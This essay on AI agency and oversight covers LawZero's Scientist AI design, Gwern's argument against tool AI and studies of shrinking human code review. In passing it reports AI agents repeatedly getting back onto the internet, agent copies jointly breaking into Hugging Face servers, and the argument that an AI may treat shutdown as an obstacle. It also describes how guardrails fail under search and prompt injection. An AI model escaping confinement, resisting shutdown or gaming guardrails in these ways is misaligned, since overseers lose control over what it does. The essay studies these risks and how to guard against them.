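Autonomy alone is a poor guide to danger. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, the same A.3 rating as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. The difference shows up in efficacy, where AlphaGo gets E.1 because it can affect only a game. They estimate efficacy by combining a system's degree of control with the kind of environment it works in:

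| Where the system acts | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a simulation | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| On the real world, but only through people | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Directly on physical objects | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Systems that can only observe get E.0 in every environment. Assistant-only deployment belongs in the middle row, one level below a system with the same degree of control over physical objects. This seems reasonable, since advice is safer than direct action but far from harmless. The route planner also makes more sense on this scale. If it largely controlled a city's traffic through the drivers who obey it, it could get E.4, the same as a Waymo self-driving car.

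The table has no obvious place for software that acts directly on other software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face handled no physical objects and didn't need a person to carry out their instructions, and the servers they broke into weren't simulated. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel face the same problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they say acts mainly through people but can affect the world more directly by sending requests to other programs. They settle on E.3. They present the table as initial guidance that needs refinement, and adding a row for digital systems would be a good first change.

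A regulator could also grade each action instead of the whole system. *When the Machine Starts to Act*, an essay about a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, asks four questions. Can the system change something outside itself? Does it choose the means? Would the results be hard to undo? Does the action matter for people, their rights or their institutions? The same assistant might search for flights and buy a non-refundable ticket, but the purchase comes much closer to a yes on all four questions. The essay recommends keeping records of how each action came about, preserving chances to interrupt or reverse it, requiring confirmation for some actions, and refusing others.

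Treating agency as a matter of degree mainly helps regulators keep oversight proportionate. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for a system at A.1, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Degrees also make rules harder to evade. If a rule exempted every system that waits for a person's approval, a company could claim the exemption by adding an "approve" button that everyone clicks without reading. If the system were instead rated on four scales, the button would lower its autonomy rating slightly at most and leave its ratings for goals and generality unchanged.

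Regulators lose certainty when they rate systems by degree. A company can easily check whether its product makes tool calls in a loop, but it could argue for months about whether the product's impact is "constrained" or "intermediate", and it would have an interest in the lower rating. The four ratings don't combine into one number, so someone has to decide whether a system at A.3 and E.3 needs more oversight than one at A.2 and E.4. A law must also specify the level at which each duty begins, so lawmakers still have to draw the kind of line that degrees were meant to replace.

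The driving levels avoid some of these difficulties because a car has a manufacturer and one main use. An AI model's ratings can change whenever a customer connects it to a new tool, even long after its release. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when a changed system becomes a different agent that needs a new profile. This also raises the question of whether the developer or the customer should have to write that profile.

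Execution is probably the best of the four criteria for legal duties that need a clear trigger, provided that the rule covers who decides as well as who carries out the action. An inspector can read a scaffold's code to see which actions run without approval, and can check the logs to see whether approvals take two seconds or two minutes. Nobody has a comparable test for adaptation, and the developer holds the evidence about training. Degrees of agency are better suited to deciding which systems to inspect first and how closely.

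## Can a system be capable without pursuing goals?

Outsiders can hardly check how a developer trained a system, but the developer could train it so that it never acquires goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to attempt this. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that he rejects the idea that people must accept agents to benefit from AI. His alternative, Scientist AI, would know as much as a frontier model but have no preference about what happens.

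If a capable system could be built without goals, confinement would have far less to withstand. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet in July because they kept looking for a way. A boundary around a system without goals would still have to cope with the system's mistakes and with outside attackers, but the system wouldn't be searching for gaps. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as resting on affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Air gaps and assistant-only deployment restrict affordances. Scientist AI would also restrict goal-directedness, while letting intelligence grow.

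Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed the design in 2025, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalized it. The formal version relies on a distinction between predicting what agents will do and making predictions in order to influence what happens. A psychologist can predict that a gambler will borrow money without wanting him to, and the proposed system would similarly forecast people's schemes without aiming to bring them about.

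### Turning text into evidence

The first step is to change the training data. People write with purposes, such as persuading or selling, and a model that learns to continue their sentences may learn those purposes too. Scientist AI would therefore sort every record into two kinds, a process LawZero calls contextualization. Direct measurements, the results of executed code and proven statements count as factual observations. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, a false claim about the Earth's shape becomes a true record when it is stored as "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" followed by the claim.

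The system then has to infer whether the claim itself is true. Suppose that a chemical has a 10 percent chance of being toxic before anyone has looked into it, and that a certain magazine would call it toxic 80 percent of the time if it were and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. Once the magazine has called it toxic, the probability is

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

If ten websites then copy the article, the figure should hardly change, because they would have copied it whether or not it was true. An ordinary language model, by contrast, becomes more likely to repeat a statement the more often that statement appears in its training text.

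The 31 percent is a Bayesian posterior, a prior estimate of probability updated on the evidence. Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, learns to approximate such posteriors for any statement in ordinary language, given a broad prior and the whole fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kinds of model it can represent, though an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

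A second network, the Explainer, generates statements that might explain the evidence, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might generate a proof sketch. When the evidence is that somebody made a claim, one of the Explainer's statements must always be that the claim is true. This trains the Predictor to estimate facts in fields where the data are almost all opinions.

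### Training without a stake in the result

Trying to predict accurately can give a system a reason to interfere, as with the oracle that forecast bread prices. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts his own team's defeat and then plays badly.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive. The scoring rule, the adjustments to the network and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on what the Predictor's answers cause once people use them. The counterfactual oracle was rewarded only for answers that nobody read, whereas the Predictor learns from a dataset that was complete before it gave any answers. If its forecasts later affect the world, the results can enter the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records. These restrictions rule out training on users' approval, as well as releasing two versions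 and keeping the one whose customers were happier.

The Predictor must still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Its training includes hypothetical questions such as "If you answered 70 percent, how likely would a bank run be?" Its score depends on the accuracy of its estimate, so training does not reward a preference for one result over another.

Bengio and colleagues also state the idea mathematically. They consider swapping futures that the prior treats as equally likely. Training must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike, so that it cannot favour either for the future it would bring about. The true posterior meets a stronger condition, because it gives the same answers after any such swap. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down at random and published forecasts can influence the direction. A Predictor with the posterior's symmetry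 could not keep pushing the number towards 5, because it would have to push equally hard towards −5. It could still keep pushing the number towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is. The definition therefore misses some kinds of steering, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the property is hard to certify by watching a system's behaviour.

### One query from start to finish

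The Predictor's answers reach users through a scaffold, which consults a guardrail before releasing anything. The guardrail is the Predictor again, this time estimating harm. LawZero illustrates the process with a dangerous question:

1. A user asks how likely it is that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin.
2. The Predictor estimates 55 percent.
3. The scaffold asks how likely a harm on its designers' list would be if the user saw that answer. The Predictor estimates 30 percent.
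4. The scaffold asks the same question for the case in which the user gets no answer. LawZero gives no figure here, so suppose it is 1 percent.
5. The scaffold compares the two risks and returns "noprediction" instead of the 55 percent.

The comparison in step 5 uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), so the excess risk from answering is

ln(0.30 ÷ 0.70) − ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 3.75.

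The scaffold withholds the answer if this excess reaches a threshold the designers choose. If the threshold is 0.5, the toxin answer is far over it. An answer that raised the risk from 1 to 1.2 percent would have an excess of about 0.18 and would pass.

Log-odds are less sensitive when the risk is already substantial, so an answer that raised the risk from 30 to 40 percent would also pass, with an excess of 0.44. Small increases can also accumulate. Ten answers that each added 0.4 would raise a risk of 1 percent to about 36 percent if the increases simply summed. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the added risk from the whole deployment, but the designers of a real system would have to show that the rule for single answers keeps the total within that limit. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which is false if a hospital is asking about an antidote.

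Forecasts can be self-fulfilling. For a bank in trouble, a low forecast of failure and a high one might each come true. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that in this design the scaffold also has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that others can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. Someone then has to write the preference down, which is better than letting training produce one unnoticed.

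### What the safety theorem bounds

A Predictor might drift into dangerous behaviour during training even if nothing rewards it. The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, limits the probability of this. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with a system that never answers. At any stage of training,

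probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

All possible Predictors can be grouped by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Some fraction of the randomly initialised Predictors in each group would be dangerous, and R is the largest of these fractions. C is the largest factor by which training could increase the dangerous fraction within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

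The proof takes only a few lines. After training, the dangerous fraction of every group is at most C × R, so the average across the groups cannot be higher. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the risk as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, but the theorem doesn't show that C or R is small, which requires separate arguments.

The argument for C is consequence-invariance. Training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident, through some feature they share with accurate ones. Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has rigged the prior or the data.

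For R, the argument is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Imagine a Predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually damages 100 healthy users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments in the same direction. If each mistake had a 1 percent chance and the mistakes were independent, the probability of making them all would be

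0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that errors are independent. That would be a bad assumption, because a network's errors tend to have common causes. A Predictor that had failed to learn that emotional dependence is harmful could get all 10,000 moments wrong, and the chance of that single misconception might be much closer to 1 percent than to 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Similarly, according to the paper's appendix, dangerous Predictors stop being rare if the harmful errors line up with ways a network can vary without much effect on its loss. This is the weakest part of the safety argument, and nobody has measured R or C for a realistic system.

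Researchers could at least try to disprove the claim by training many Predictors, comparing those with similar losses and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a small R, though finding none would not confirm it. The paper also offers a simpler guarantee that doesn't need C. The system is safe if training brings the Predictor close enough to the posterior and the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. How close a real training run would get remains an open question.

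### What the proof leaves out, and what exists so far

The theorem is about one danger, a Predictor that is itself misaligned. Bengio and colleagues exclude several others:

- misuse by people who put honest predictions to harmful ends;
- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power;
- questions designed to trick the system;
- agents built on top of the Predictor, and groups of Predictors that interact.

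The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so if the data contain no sign of a hazard, a Predictor could count as safe and still contribute to an unforeseen disaster.

The largest gap is contextualization, for which the paper gives requirements but no algorithm, although the safety of everything later depends on sorting an enormous quantity of text correctly. The Predictor also starts from random weights instead of an existing language model, so a frontier-scale version would need its own expensive training run.

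In 2025, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at that scale. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes his reason for needing that scale: the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the work is under way and that each component is being tested at increasing sizes.

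As of November 2026, no one appears to have published a trained Predictor or a test of contextualization, so for now the case for Scientist AI rests on arguments. LawZero's research page, which may be incomplete, includes an experiment on whether existing language models notice disturbances to their internal activity, but that is a different question.

### Imitating people who have goals

A predictor of human text can behave like an agent because people are agents. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that this happens with language models. A model that has only learned the statistics of text has no preferences about the world, but if someone uses it to write what an ambitious politician would say next, it may produce a politician's plans.

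Contextualization is supposed to prevent this by changing what the system learns to do. To explain why a swindler wrote "trust me", the Predictor has to represent his motives, but it doesn't have to write his next message. This reply is convincing if the Predictor keeps "this is true" apart from "people say this" on subjects where it has seen almost only opinions. Bengio and colleagues list that as an assumption to test. For example, a tester could word the same question in several ways, as a fact and as somebody's claim, and check whether the answers are consistent.

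To support their case for the Predictor's abilities, Fornasiere and colleagues argue that it would lose none of the information in ordinary text, so a suitable series of questions could recover a language model's next-word predictions. The same questions would recover the imitated politician, which makes the objection harder to dismiss. They suggest that a public version should refuse questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Applied strictly, this rule would also block forecasts of elections and strikes, which are among the things people would most like to ask about.

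### Planning and wanting

Yudkowsky's objection to Karnofsky's tool also applies to a Predictor: hard problems take a clever search. A Predictor may have to look for a proof even to estimate the probability that a conjecture is true. Training might then produce a planner inside the network whose aims extend beyond the question.

LawZero proposes doing most of the searching outside the part of the system that has to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues divide the system into a generator, which may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, and an estimator, which judges them. Computer scientists already pair powerful, untrusted provers with simple, trusted verifiers. This works very well for proofs, but if the generator argues that a reform will reduce crime, a fault in the estimator's judgement could lead it to accept a bad argument.

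Bengio and colleagues concede that a planner could hide in the Predictor's weights without ever stating its aims. They reply that it could do harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong estimates, and that such patterns are rare. Their reply therefore depends on R, which nobody has measured.

Nate Soares of MIRI argues more broadly that being able to do long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same thing. He uses "wanting" to describe behaviour, without making any claim about feelings. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, as a chess program reaches checkmate however its opponent plays. Large engineering projects are full of surprises, and a system that drifted towards a different target after each one would never finish. A system that does finish must therefore keep returning to its target.

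Soares adds that an AI may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people acquired a collection of appetites instead and later invented contraception. An AI trained to overcome obstacles could similarly end up with aims of its own and treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise argues that AI systems behave more like agents as developers train them on harder and longer tasks.

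The July break-in fits this account well, since the agents kept going each time a route was blocked. But Soares's argument applies less to a Predictor, which answers one question, keeps no memory of it, and never has to recover from a surprise. The argument does suggest that a Predictor alone could not run a long project, because someone or something else would have to keep the work on course.

If a scaffold did that, the whole system would want things in Soares's sense. But a person could read the system's target in the scaffold's code, whereas a trained agent's target is hidden in its weights. This answers much of his worry about accidental aims, as long as the scaffold doesn't rely on another trained agent for the long-term planning.

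### Adding a loop

A short loop of code could turn even a perfectly disinterested Predictor into part of an agent, as such a loop does with a chat model. The code would ask the Predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve some goal, then carry out the one most likely to succeed. This agent would be very capable because the Predictor forecasts consequences honestly.

Bengio and colleagues don't deny this. They want any agency to be in explicit code, with the Predictor checking proposed actions for harm. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how a scaffold might propose a software patch and the Predictor would forecast what installing it could do. Other, partly independent controls would back up the Predictor. This setup could be useful for the agents that companies already run, even if nobody ever replaces agents with Predictors.

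The guardrail is more likely to let a harmful plan through when a program is searching for plans. If it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, it will almost always stop a person who proposes a single bad plan. But a scaffold that tries 5,000 harmful variations will get about five past it on average, without any intention to deceive. The safety theorem covers errors that arise by accident in training, whereas this kind of search selects for whatever errors exist.

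Anyone who obtained the Predictor's weights could remove the guardrail and write a different goal into the loop. An air gap would therefore be just as important for preventing theft, even though it would be less important for containing a system without goals. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that access would need to be restricted and regulated.

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed getting capability from a large collection of AI services instead of an all-purpose agent. Each service would have a bounded task and limited time and resources. A translation service might need extensive knowledge of law and medicine, but its job would end when it had translated the page. Services could also automate AI research, with one proposing designs and another testing them, so rapid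 progress would not require a single system that improves itself.

Drexler's model is less demanding than Bengio's in that a developer could build its services with existing training methods. A service may learn by reinforcement and pursue its task vigorously, as long as the task stays small. Scientist AI may be asked questions of any breadth, but its Predictor needs a new training method because it must not be rewarded for what its answers bring about.

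Drexler argued that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling advantage over such services. This now looks wrong as a forecast of what companies would build. Companies sell one general model that programs, does research and operates a browser, because customers find that more convenient than choosing among hundreds of specialised systems. People still use these agents partly as he described, since a typical run has one task and ends when the task is done.

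The general model weakens the safety case, though. A translation service can't break into a server if it never learned how, but a general model brings all its abilities to every task, and only its instructions and permissions confine it to that task. OpenAI's agents in July each had a bounded task, but hundreds joined the same attack. Drexler had suggested guarding against collusion by making systems different from one another, but copies of one model lack that difference.

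He has since written that dangerous agents could emerge relatively easily, perhaps unavoidably, and that he wanted to widen the range of designs people consider. If he is right, developers can still build bounded services, but they have to enforce the boundaries themselves because a general model will not come with them.

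## How much is lost by keeping a person between the system and the action?

An AI system that needs a person's approval to act must wait for that person. Karnofsky thought that tools would be extraordinarily useful anyway. The writer Gwern disagreed for two reasons in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. His economic argument is that people want results, and human approval delays them. His argument about intelligence is that a system gets better even at answering questions if it can choose what to compute, look up or try. A company could accept either argument and reject the other.

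### The cost of waiting for approval

Gwern points out that a driver uses directions to reach a destination and would prefer not to drive at all, and that an investor wants profits, not excellent advice about which share to hold for the next few microseconds. A tool leaves the last part of the job to its user, so Gwern expects customers to prefer a system that does the whole job, unless it is considerably worse.

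Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the cost of the delay. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ s].

If a job needs 90 hours of work and 10 hours of human approval, an AI system that does the work 20 times faster cuts the 90 hours to 4.5. The whole job then takes 14.5 hours instead of 100, which is 6.9 times faster. Even if the work took no time, the approval would still take 10 hours, so the job could run at most 10 times faster.

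A better system makes the approver harder to justify, because the approver catches as many mistakes as before but holds up far more work. In the same example, dropping approval before the AI arrived would have cut the job from 100 hours to 90, which allows 11 percent more jobs in the same time. With the AI, it cuts the job from 14.5 hours to 4.5, which allows more than three times as many jobs.

Gwern's extreme case is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading decision, better software can at most double the firm's trading speed. Profitable firms therefore keep few people in the loop. Gwern was not surprised that the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 2012, when faulty software traded for roughly 45 minutes before anyone stopped it.

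Most companies are not in that position. A reviewer can check one job while the machine works on the next, and several reviewers can work at once. Reviewers can also approve only the risky steps. If approving those takes 2 of the 10 hours, the job above takes 6.5 hours and runs about 15 times faster. But Amdahl's law assumes that the amount to approve stays the same, and an AI system that writes longer programs gives reviewers more to read.

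### When is removing the person worth the errors?

Suppose that one approval costs c, including the delay, and that an action is bad with probability p. The reviewer catches a share q of the bad actions, and each one that gets through costs H. Removing the reviewer pays if

c > p × q × H.

If an approval costs £5, one action in 200 is bad and the reviewer catches 80 percent of the bad ones, approval breaks even when a bad action costs £1,250. A company would then sensibly stop requiring approval for edits that cost £200 to undo and keep requiring it for payments that could lose £50,000. If a better model makes only one bad action in 2,000, the break-even point rises to £12,500, so companies will tend to drop approval for actions with cheap mistakes before they drop it for those with expensive ones.

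The reviewer's share q also falls when people tire or come to trust the system too much, and a reviewer can introduce new errors. Gwern describes this in "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, people mainly picked among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. But chess is a favourable example for removing people, because the program can see the whole board and nobody outside the game suffers if it loses.

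H also includes only the decision-maker's own losses, which may be much less than the total. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the damage was to Hugging Face. A company that ignores other people's losses will remove its approvers too early, even if it calculates correctly. Making the company liable for those losses would raise H and make more approvals worth paying for.

### Better answers through choosing what to try

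Gwern's argument about intelligence would apply even if customers wanted only answers. An engineer who needs to know, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 at which a material fails would need about 1,000 tests if she had to fix the list in advance. She needs only 10 if she can choose each test after seeing the last result, because she can start at 500 and halve the remaining range each time. Gwern cites a similar result from active learning, in which a system picks examples for a person to label. On a simple problem, this cuts the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). The gain is usually smaller on real problems, which are messier.

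A fixed dataset may also leave out what the system most needs to learn. A collection of random robot-arm movements would contain hardly any successful grips, because gripping takes a long sequence of precise movements. A robot that can try its best guess, see what happens and try again learns much faster. AlphaGo began by learning to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that did not appear in the human games.

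Gwern uses "action" very broadly, and most of the choices he lists have no effect outside the computer.

| What the system chooses | Example | Effect on the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of an input to concentrate on, and for how long | Attention, the mechanism at the heart of modern language models | None |
| Which examples to train on | Repeating the hard ones | None |
| How to build the next network | Automated searches over designs | None |
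| What to practise | AlphaGo's games against itself | None |
| What to look up | Querying a search engine for useful training images | Slight: the requests go out |
| What to try physically | A robot arm learning to grip | Direct |

An approval rule mainly affects the last two rows. A developer can let a system make all the other choices freely and then deploy it only to answer questions. Such a system would be a tool by the execution criterion and an agent by the training criterion. Assistant-only deployment therefore gives up little of the intelligence Gwern has in mind, and a person can often supply the rest. In the temperature example, someone would have to approve 10 tests. A design such as Scientist AI risks a greater loss because it restricts how the system learns as well as what it may do.

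Language models also fit the argument poorly, because they learned a great deal from predicting a fixed collection of text. A developer could not run trillions of training steps if each one had to wait for an event in the world. Gwern himself was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after training only on prediction. Developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, which suggests that prediction was not enough for what they wanted, though much of what they wanted was models that could act.

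### The proof that an agent is never worse

Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or exceed a tool:

1. An agent can do everything a tool can do, and can take other actions as well.
2. Where those actions would not help, the agent can limit itself to communicating and so do as well as the tool.
3. Where they would help, the agent can do better.

In mathematical terms, call a rule for what to do in every situation a policy. If T is the set of policies open to the tool, A is the set open to the agent and V measures how good a policy is, then A contains all of T, and

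max V over A ≥ max V over T.

This is true of the best policy in each set, but training may not find it. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where action does not help, and a long enough horizon to benefit from its experiments where it does.

The proof also needs V to include the harm that actions do. Suppose giving advice is worth 10 and harms nobody, while acting is worth 14 but does 9 worth of harm. An agent trained on a score that leaves out the harm will choose to act, since 14 is more than 10, and people end up with a net value of 5 instead of 10. If the score included the harm, the agent would give advice and match the tool, as in the proof.

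Even an agent that has learned when to refrain is not equivalent to a tool, because its restraint depends on its motivation and a tool's limits do not. An email assistant might send only the messages its owner asks for until it reads a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions. Those instructions can't make it send email if nobody has connected it to a program that does so. The proof compares an ideal agent with an ideal tool, but people restrict AI systems because the systems may be far from ideal.

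### What developers install

If Gwern's economic argument is right, we should expect people who have the choice to move from systems that read to systems that act. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. "Tool" here means a program that an agent can call, not the opposite of an agent. All used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the system. Fourteen experts checked samples and agreed with the model 81 percent of the time.

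Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads, and from 21 to 71 percent among tools from registered companies. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The trend is clear in the downloads but not in the tools developers published, only 36 percent of which could act.

Downloads are a rough guide to use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 software packages to download figures, and counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package. A developer who installs a package and abandons it counts the same as one who relies on it every day, and Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Software and IT packages accounted for 90 percent of downloads, so the figures are also weak evidence about hospitals or law firms. In high-stakes occupations, the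 tools mostly handled the safer parts of the work. Medical tools, for instance, could process images but not authorise prescriptions. Payments were an exception. The number of packages able to make them grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The shift supports the claim that people want systems that act, but an action tool may still require permission for every action. Stein cites a survey of people who build and deploy agents, in which 68 percent limited their agents' autonomy, typically allowing no more than ten steps before a person stepped in. Developers can evidently want both agents and approvals, at least while agents make frequent mistakes.

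### What happened to code review

Programming provides much better evidence about approval, because companies record approvals. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a business software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. It uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It estimates the effect of AI by comparing how each developer's output changed after adopting AI with how output changed over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

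The company met its target in the tenth month, when developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Not all of the increase was due to AI. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI made a developer about 1.5 times as productive by this measure, and some of their other methods gave smaller effects. Pull requests also got larger on average, so developers had not simply split the same work into more pieces.

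Reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. At their old workload, those reviewers could have handled about half of the pull requests. The company turned to automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
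| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Approvals without any comment stayed at about half of all pull requests, so most of the review that disappeared was the more careful kind. Late in the study, the company also began to allow some changes with only AI review and automatic approval. This is what Gwern's economic argument predicts. Managers had set a target for output and human review slowed progress toward it, so review declined without managers having to decide that it was useless.

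The company seems to have lost little by it so far. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss many defects, security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. Disastrous changes are also rare, so an average over thousands of changes is weak evidence about the ones that most need approval.

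One company with an ambitious target and no limit on AI spending may not be typical, but open projects show some of the same pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though maintainers may have looked at some without leaving a trace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users account for it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50 percent before agents came into use, and it then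 fell below 30 percent.

Developers disagree about human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees it as the bottleneck limiting AI's benefits and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. Automating review may not resolve the disagreement, because the surveyed developers who used AI review did not find it any easier to keep up.

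### Are approvals the bottleneck?

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, before the tool could have affected the comparison. The study covered autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that a developer supervises in real time; and agents that work alone until a task is done. The table shows the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

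| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate |

All three tools together raised commits by about 180 percent, but releases rose by only about 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, where a value of zero would mean that no amount of AI output could make up for missing human effort. In their model, unlimited AI output at one stage can raise output at the next by at most

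(1 − θ) raised to the power σ ÷ (σ − 1),

where σ is the elasticity and θ is how strongly the next stage's output depends on the AI's part. If θ is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, the limit is 10, the same as in the Amdahl example. With their estimate of 0.25, it is only about 2.2. The model holds human effort fixed, however, and a real company would move people to wherever the work was piling up.

This is weaker evidence for removing people than it may look, because approval is only part of what they do after the code exists. They also fit the pieces together, decide what is worth building and judge when it is ready. An agent that no longer needed approval would still leave most of that work to somebody. Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They can't tell whether the extra apps were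 poor or users had not found them yet, but dropping code review would not fix either problem.

The effect on releases came from autocomplete, which added 10 percent, and supervised agents, which added a further 20 percent, for a combined gain of about 32 percent. Autonomous agents could not publish releases themselves, so the study could not measure what they might add. Supervised agents added more than autocomplete, as Gwern would expect, but developers were watching them and approving their changes.

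### The case that tools are enough

Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark are physicists who lead the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. They argue that people can get most of the benefits of AI from tools, though their idea of a tool is broader than Karnofsky's. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre objects to systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, so a self-driving car that can only drive would be acceptable.

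The case for keeping a person between the system and the action is strongest where steps other than approval take most of the time. Suppose an AI system proposes a drug, a scientist takes a week to decide whether to pursue it, and the trials take six years. Removing the scientist would save about 0.3 percent of the total time. Many of the benefits people hope for from AI, such as new medicines and materials, depend on slow physical work like this. Approval takes up a much larger share of the time in trading, online customer service and programming, where the rest of the job takes minutes or less.

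Gwern could accept all of this and still expect agents to outcompete tools. Aguirre and Tegmark's claim is about how much benefit society can get from tools, while Gwern's economic argument is about which product customers will choose. If a tool provides 90 percent of an agent's benefit at the same price, society loses little by using only tools, but each customer still has a reason to buy the agent. Evidence that tools are nearly as good would therefore lower the estimated loss from restricting agents without making the restriction easier to maintain.

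None of these studies measures how much of the benefit tools can supply. An experiment could give the same model and the same jobs to randomly chosen teams under three rules: the model only advises, it acts with approval, or it acts alone. A fourth set of teams would work without AI. Suppose the teams without AI finish 10 jobs a month, those with advice 18, those with approved actions 26 and those whose model acts alone 30. Advice would then provide 40 percent of the possible gain and approved action 80 percent. The researchers would have to count finished work that somebody uses, not commits, and subtract the harm caused by errors, including harm to people outside the team. They would also have to repeat the experiment with each generation of models, because approval takes up a growing share of the time as the rest of the job gets faster.

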